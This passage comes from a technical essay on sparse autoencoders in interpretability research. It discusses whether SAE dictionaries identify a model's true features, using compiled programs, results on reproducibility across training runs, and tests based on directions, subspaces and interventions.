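| Separate checks: previous token is a | 0 | 0.691 | 0.009 | 0.586 |

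The compiler's pair performs best in every case, but one random pair comes within 1% of a perfect prediction. Trying 500 pairs made such a close match more likely, as did the simplicity of the task. The compiler's pair has an advantage because the change to be explained came from removing that same pair. As Lžičař says, the experiment tests whether a candidate can explain a known effect. It doesn't show that anyone could find the right pair without the compiler, and it involves no SAEs.

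At the final output of each program, all 500 random pairs do as well as the compiler's pair. This is probably because the component has only two possible results, yes and no, and its output goes straight to the answer. A candidate pair has two adjustable amounts and only two responses to match, so almost any pair can match them exactly.

Lžičař also tried a looser intervention that lets the two directions mix, which gives it four adjustable amounts instead of two. In three of the four intermediate components, between 99.8% and 100% of the random pairs then did as well as the compiler's pair. These random pairs span different planes from the compiler's pair, so the looser test fails to identify even the right plane.

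The weights can single out the compiler's features, but only relative to a particular kind of change and only where later layers respond in enough different ways. A researcher who says an intervention confirmed a feature should also report how many random directions would have passed the same test.

### Dictionaries that differ in trained models

The ambiguity may be peculiar to small compiled models with one-hot variables. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about trained networks. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, they argue that under certain conditions a network represents the true features of its data linearly, and that sparse coding can then recover those features up to their order. Among these conditions, the network must have reached the best possible solution to its task, and all the features must matter for that task. They rely on compressed sensing,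 a theory about recovering sparse strengths when the directions are already known. An SAE also has to learn the directions. Hillar and Sommer describe this as a harder problem, and it requires their extra conditions on the samples.

SAEs trained on language models don't all produce the same list of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) looked for a set of units that would be complete and whose members couldn't be broken down further. They inserted latents from a large SAE into a smaller one. Some could replace similar latents in the smaller SAE, while others improved its performance, so it had been missing something. An earlier workshop paper, *Stitching Sparse Autoencoders of Different Sizes* (2024), found that cosine similarity can usually distinguish the two kinds, because those that improve performance don't resemble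 anything in the smaller SAE.

The larger SAEs' latents weren't basic units either. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the directions of the first SAE's latents. It split a latent for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

This evidence counts against treating any one SAE's latents as the model's list of features, but it doesn't quite support the objection about equally good dictionaries. A larger SAE usually reconstructs better than a small one, so the two dictionaries don't fit equally well. A meta-SAE also can't show which level the model uses. The pair dictionary's 20 directions are the 20 original activations scaled to length 1, so a meta-SAE trained on them has the same ambiguity as the first SAE. If it splits "c at position 2" into a token and a position, this might be because someone made it narrow enough. To find out whether a language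 model uses "Einstein" as a unit, one would have to examine what later layers read.

SAEs that differ only in their random starting values give a more direct test. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* counts a latent as shared between two SAEs if it passes the encoder-and-decoder matching described earlier, at a cosine threshold of 0.7. By this measure, two SAEs with 32,768 latents trained on Pythia-160M, a small language model, shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Meta's Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of latents still appeared in only one.

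A latent can be readable even when it has no counterpart in another SAE. In one SAE, a latent responded to definite articles and other common words in legal language, and a language model's description of it scored 0.91 out of 1. Its closest match in the other SAE had a similarity of just 0.27 and responded to punctuation and short connecting words. A latent's readability is therefore weak evidence that another training run would produce it too.

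It is unclear how much of this disagreement comes from dictionaries that are equally good. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* attributes it to training runs stopping at different local minima, which may not be equally good. Longer training increased the overlap, which fits that explanation. However, SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. The shift by v would lead us to expect this, since the L1 penalty is lower for some shifts than for others, while the TopK objective is the same for all of them. This evidence is only suggestive, because a compiled model differs from Pythia in many ways.

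The amount of data matters as well. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compared SAEs trained on fewer activations with one trained on 500 million, using the same definition of a shared latent. On Google's Gemma-2-2B, that study found:

| Activations | Shared latents, BatchTopK | Shared latents, ReLU with L1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

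SAEs trained on 25 to 50 million activations often reconstructed almost as well as the full SAE. Two SAEs can therefore perform similarly even when most of their latents differ. The overlap in latents was still rising at 50 million activations, though, so some of the disagreement in the smaller runs comes from a lack of data.

Even these percentages may be too high, because the SAEs may have started from the same random values. In two of the study's three examples of matched latents, the latent has the same index in both SAEs (2782 in one example, 1507 in the other). With at least 16,384 latents in each SAE, this would be very unlikely if the starting values were different. One of these pairs has a similarity below 0.2, so the match may be due mostly to a shared start. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* suggests that an earlier comparison of SAEs for adjacent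 layers of Gemma may have the same problem.

The study also includes a proof that an SAE trained on a large enough sample will learn the same features as one trained on the full data. The proof assumes that all dictionaries with the lowest possible loss have the same directions, but the objection is that they can have different ones. The assumption is false for a TopK SAE with k = 2 on tokens and positions, since every v gives zero loss, so no amount of data would make two such SAEs learn the same features.

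### Identifying features from the maps between layers

If activations from one layer aren't enough, a natural remedy is to use how they change from layer to layer. Dhor and Chen (2026) propose a mathematically ambitious version of this in *Intrinsic Structure*. They treat depth as time, so each layer moves a token's residual stream forward by one step. They then look for a set of measurements on the stream whose values after a layer are a linear function of their values before it, plus whatever attention brings in from other tokens.

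The matrix of that linear function depends on the choice of coordinates, but its eigenvalues don't. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a direction that it otherwise leaves unchanged. Dhor and Chen prove that one can estimate the eigenvalues from data, with an error that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of samples. They also argue that SAEs disagree with each other because the SAE objective omits the layer maps, and they propose a penalty that adds them. This penalty reduced the difference between the eigenvalues estimated from two halves of the data by 41% at the same sparsity.

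However, eigenvalues do not identify the features. For example, with the 14 coordinates as the measurements, the layer in frac_prevs that writes is_x keeps every coordinate and adds tokens:x to is_x. All 14 eigenvalues of this map are 1, the same as for a layer that does nothing, so even perfect estimates of them would reveal nothing about is_x. The matrix entry that connects tokens:x to is_x does show what the layer writes, but that entry depends on the coordinates.

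Dhor and Chen report similar limits on trained models. The directions associated with their eigenvalues predicted how removing parts of the model would affect indirect object identification better than random directions did, but worse than principal components. Their method also classified two copies of one architecture, trained from different random seeds, as distinct. They conclude that "the identifiable object and the legible object are not the same object". That seems a fair reading of their results, although it concerns the particular object they chose to identify. Transcoders also use information from both sides of a layer, and they recovered known neurons better than SAEs did.

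### Directions, subspaces and interventions

Saying that an SAE "found the variable" can mean that a latent has the right direction, that a group of latents isolates the variable, or that changing the latents has the right effect. The shift by v and the four dictionaries for tokens and positions show how much results on these three criteria can differ. In the table, v has length 1 and is perpendicular to all nine compiler directions. The last column shows whether replacing the token latents with those from another input, at a different position, changes only the token.

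| Dictionary | Cosine of a latent with its nearest known feature | What is left of "c at position 2" when its token latent is off | Token replaced from another position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler's | 1 | Position 2 | Correct |
| Shifted by v | 0.71 | Position 2, minus v | Correct |
| Centred | 0.87 or 0.89 | Position 2 and the average token | Correct |
| Default | 0.71 | Position 2 and the token x | Correct |
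| Pair | 0.71 | Nothing | Wrong |

Three of the dictionaries have the same cosine, but only the pair dictionary fails to treat the token as a separate variable.

Matching each direction is the right test for claims about a direction used on its own. Researchers often steer a model by adding a latent's direction to its activations, or multiply the direction by a later layer's weights to see what that layer would read. The shift by v matters for both uses. If v lies along is_x, adding the shifted latent for c also marks the token as an x, and the attention head counts it. An SAE with such a latent is bad for steering, and the test can fairly count this against it even though no loss on these activations would have prevented the shift.

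Cosines are a much less fair way to decide which SAE design is better at finding one-hot variables, because the score then depends largely on a vector that the data don't determine. This problem mostly doesn't arise for numerical variables such as frac_prevs, because the activations determine the direction, and it doesn't arise for artificial data that meet the conditions of the uniqueness theorems. A researcher can check those conditions before training. Garfinkle and Hillar note that no efficient general method is known, but a compiled program with 14 features is small enough to check by brute force.

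A test of whether latents isolate a variable's subspace is closer to what the activations determine. To be fair to shifted dictionaries, it should use differences between latent directions, such as the direction for c minus the direction for a, because the shift v cancels. Such a test can show whether an SAE has separated the token from the position. Some evidence suggests that SAEs are reproducible at the level of subspaces. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* cites the finding of *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that latents which change from run to run cluster in small subspaces that stay the same.

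Comparisons that ignore individual directions can also reveal a lot about a program, even if the activations don't determine each direction. Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms in RASP for checking whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. Four sort the numbers and two count them. They made 100 different networks for each algorithm, all with nearly identical behaviour, and measured how well a linear map could turn one network's activations into another's. On a scale from 0 to 1, the four sorting algorithms had an average similarity of 0.43 to each other and only 0.01 to the counting ones.

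The drawback of a subspace test is that it doesn't check whether individual latents have individual meanings, which is what people want from SAEs. PCA can already separate the token from the position. A subspace test on the last layer of frac_prevs also can't require an SAE to separate the duplicates is_x and tokens:x.

Interventions are the right test for claims about how the model uses a variable. Dictionaries that work equally well score equally on this test, which answers most of the objection, and the pair dictionary still fails. The program should define the correct result of each intervention. It does so for replacing the token `c` with `a`, but usually not for switching off a token latent, because every position in a program input has a token. As the table shows, switching off the latent has a different effect in every dictionary, and in the default dictionary it turns the `c` into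 an `x`.

This standard also has limits. It can't be used to judge whether an SAE found tokens:a, because the program never uses the difference between a, b and c. An auditor might still want to know that the model stores that difference. The merged latent for tokens:x and is_x passes every test of is_x but suggests the wrong label. Lžičař's ties show that a pass can mean very little near the output or when the intervention has too many adjustable parts. After compression, the program may also no longer describe the model exactly, as sort_unique showed.
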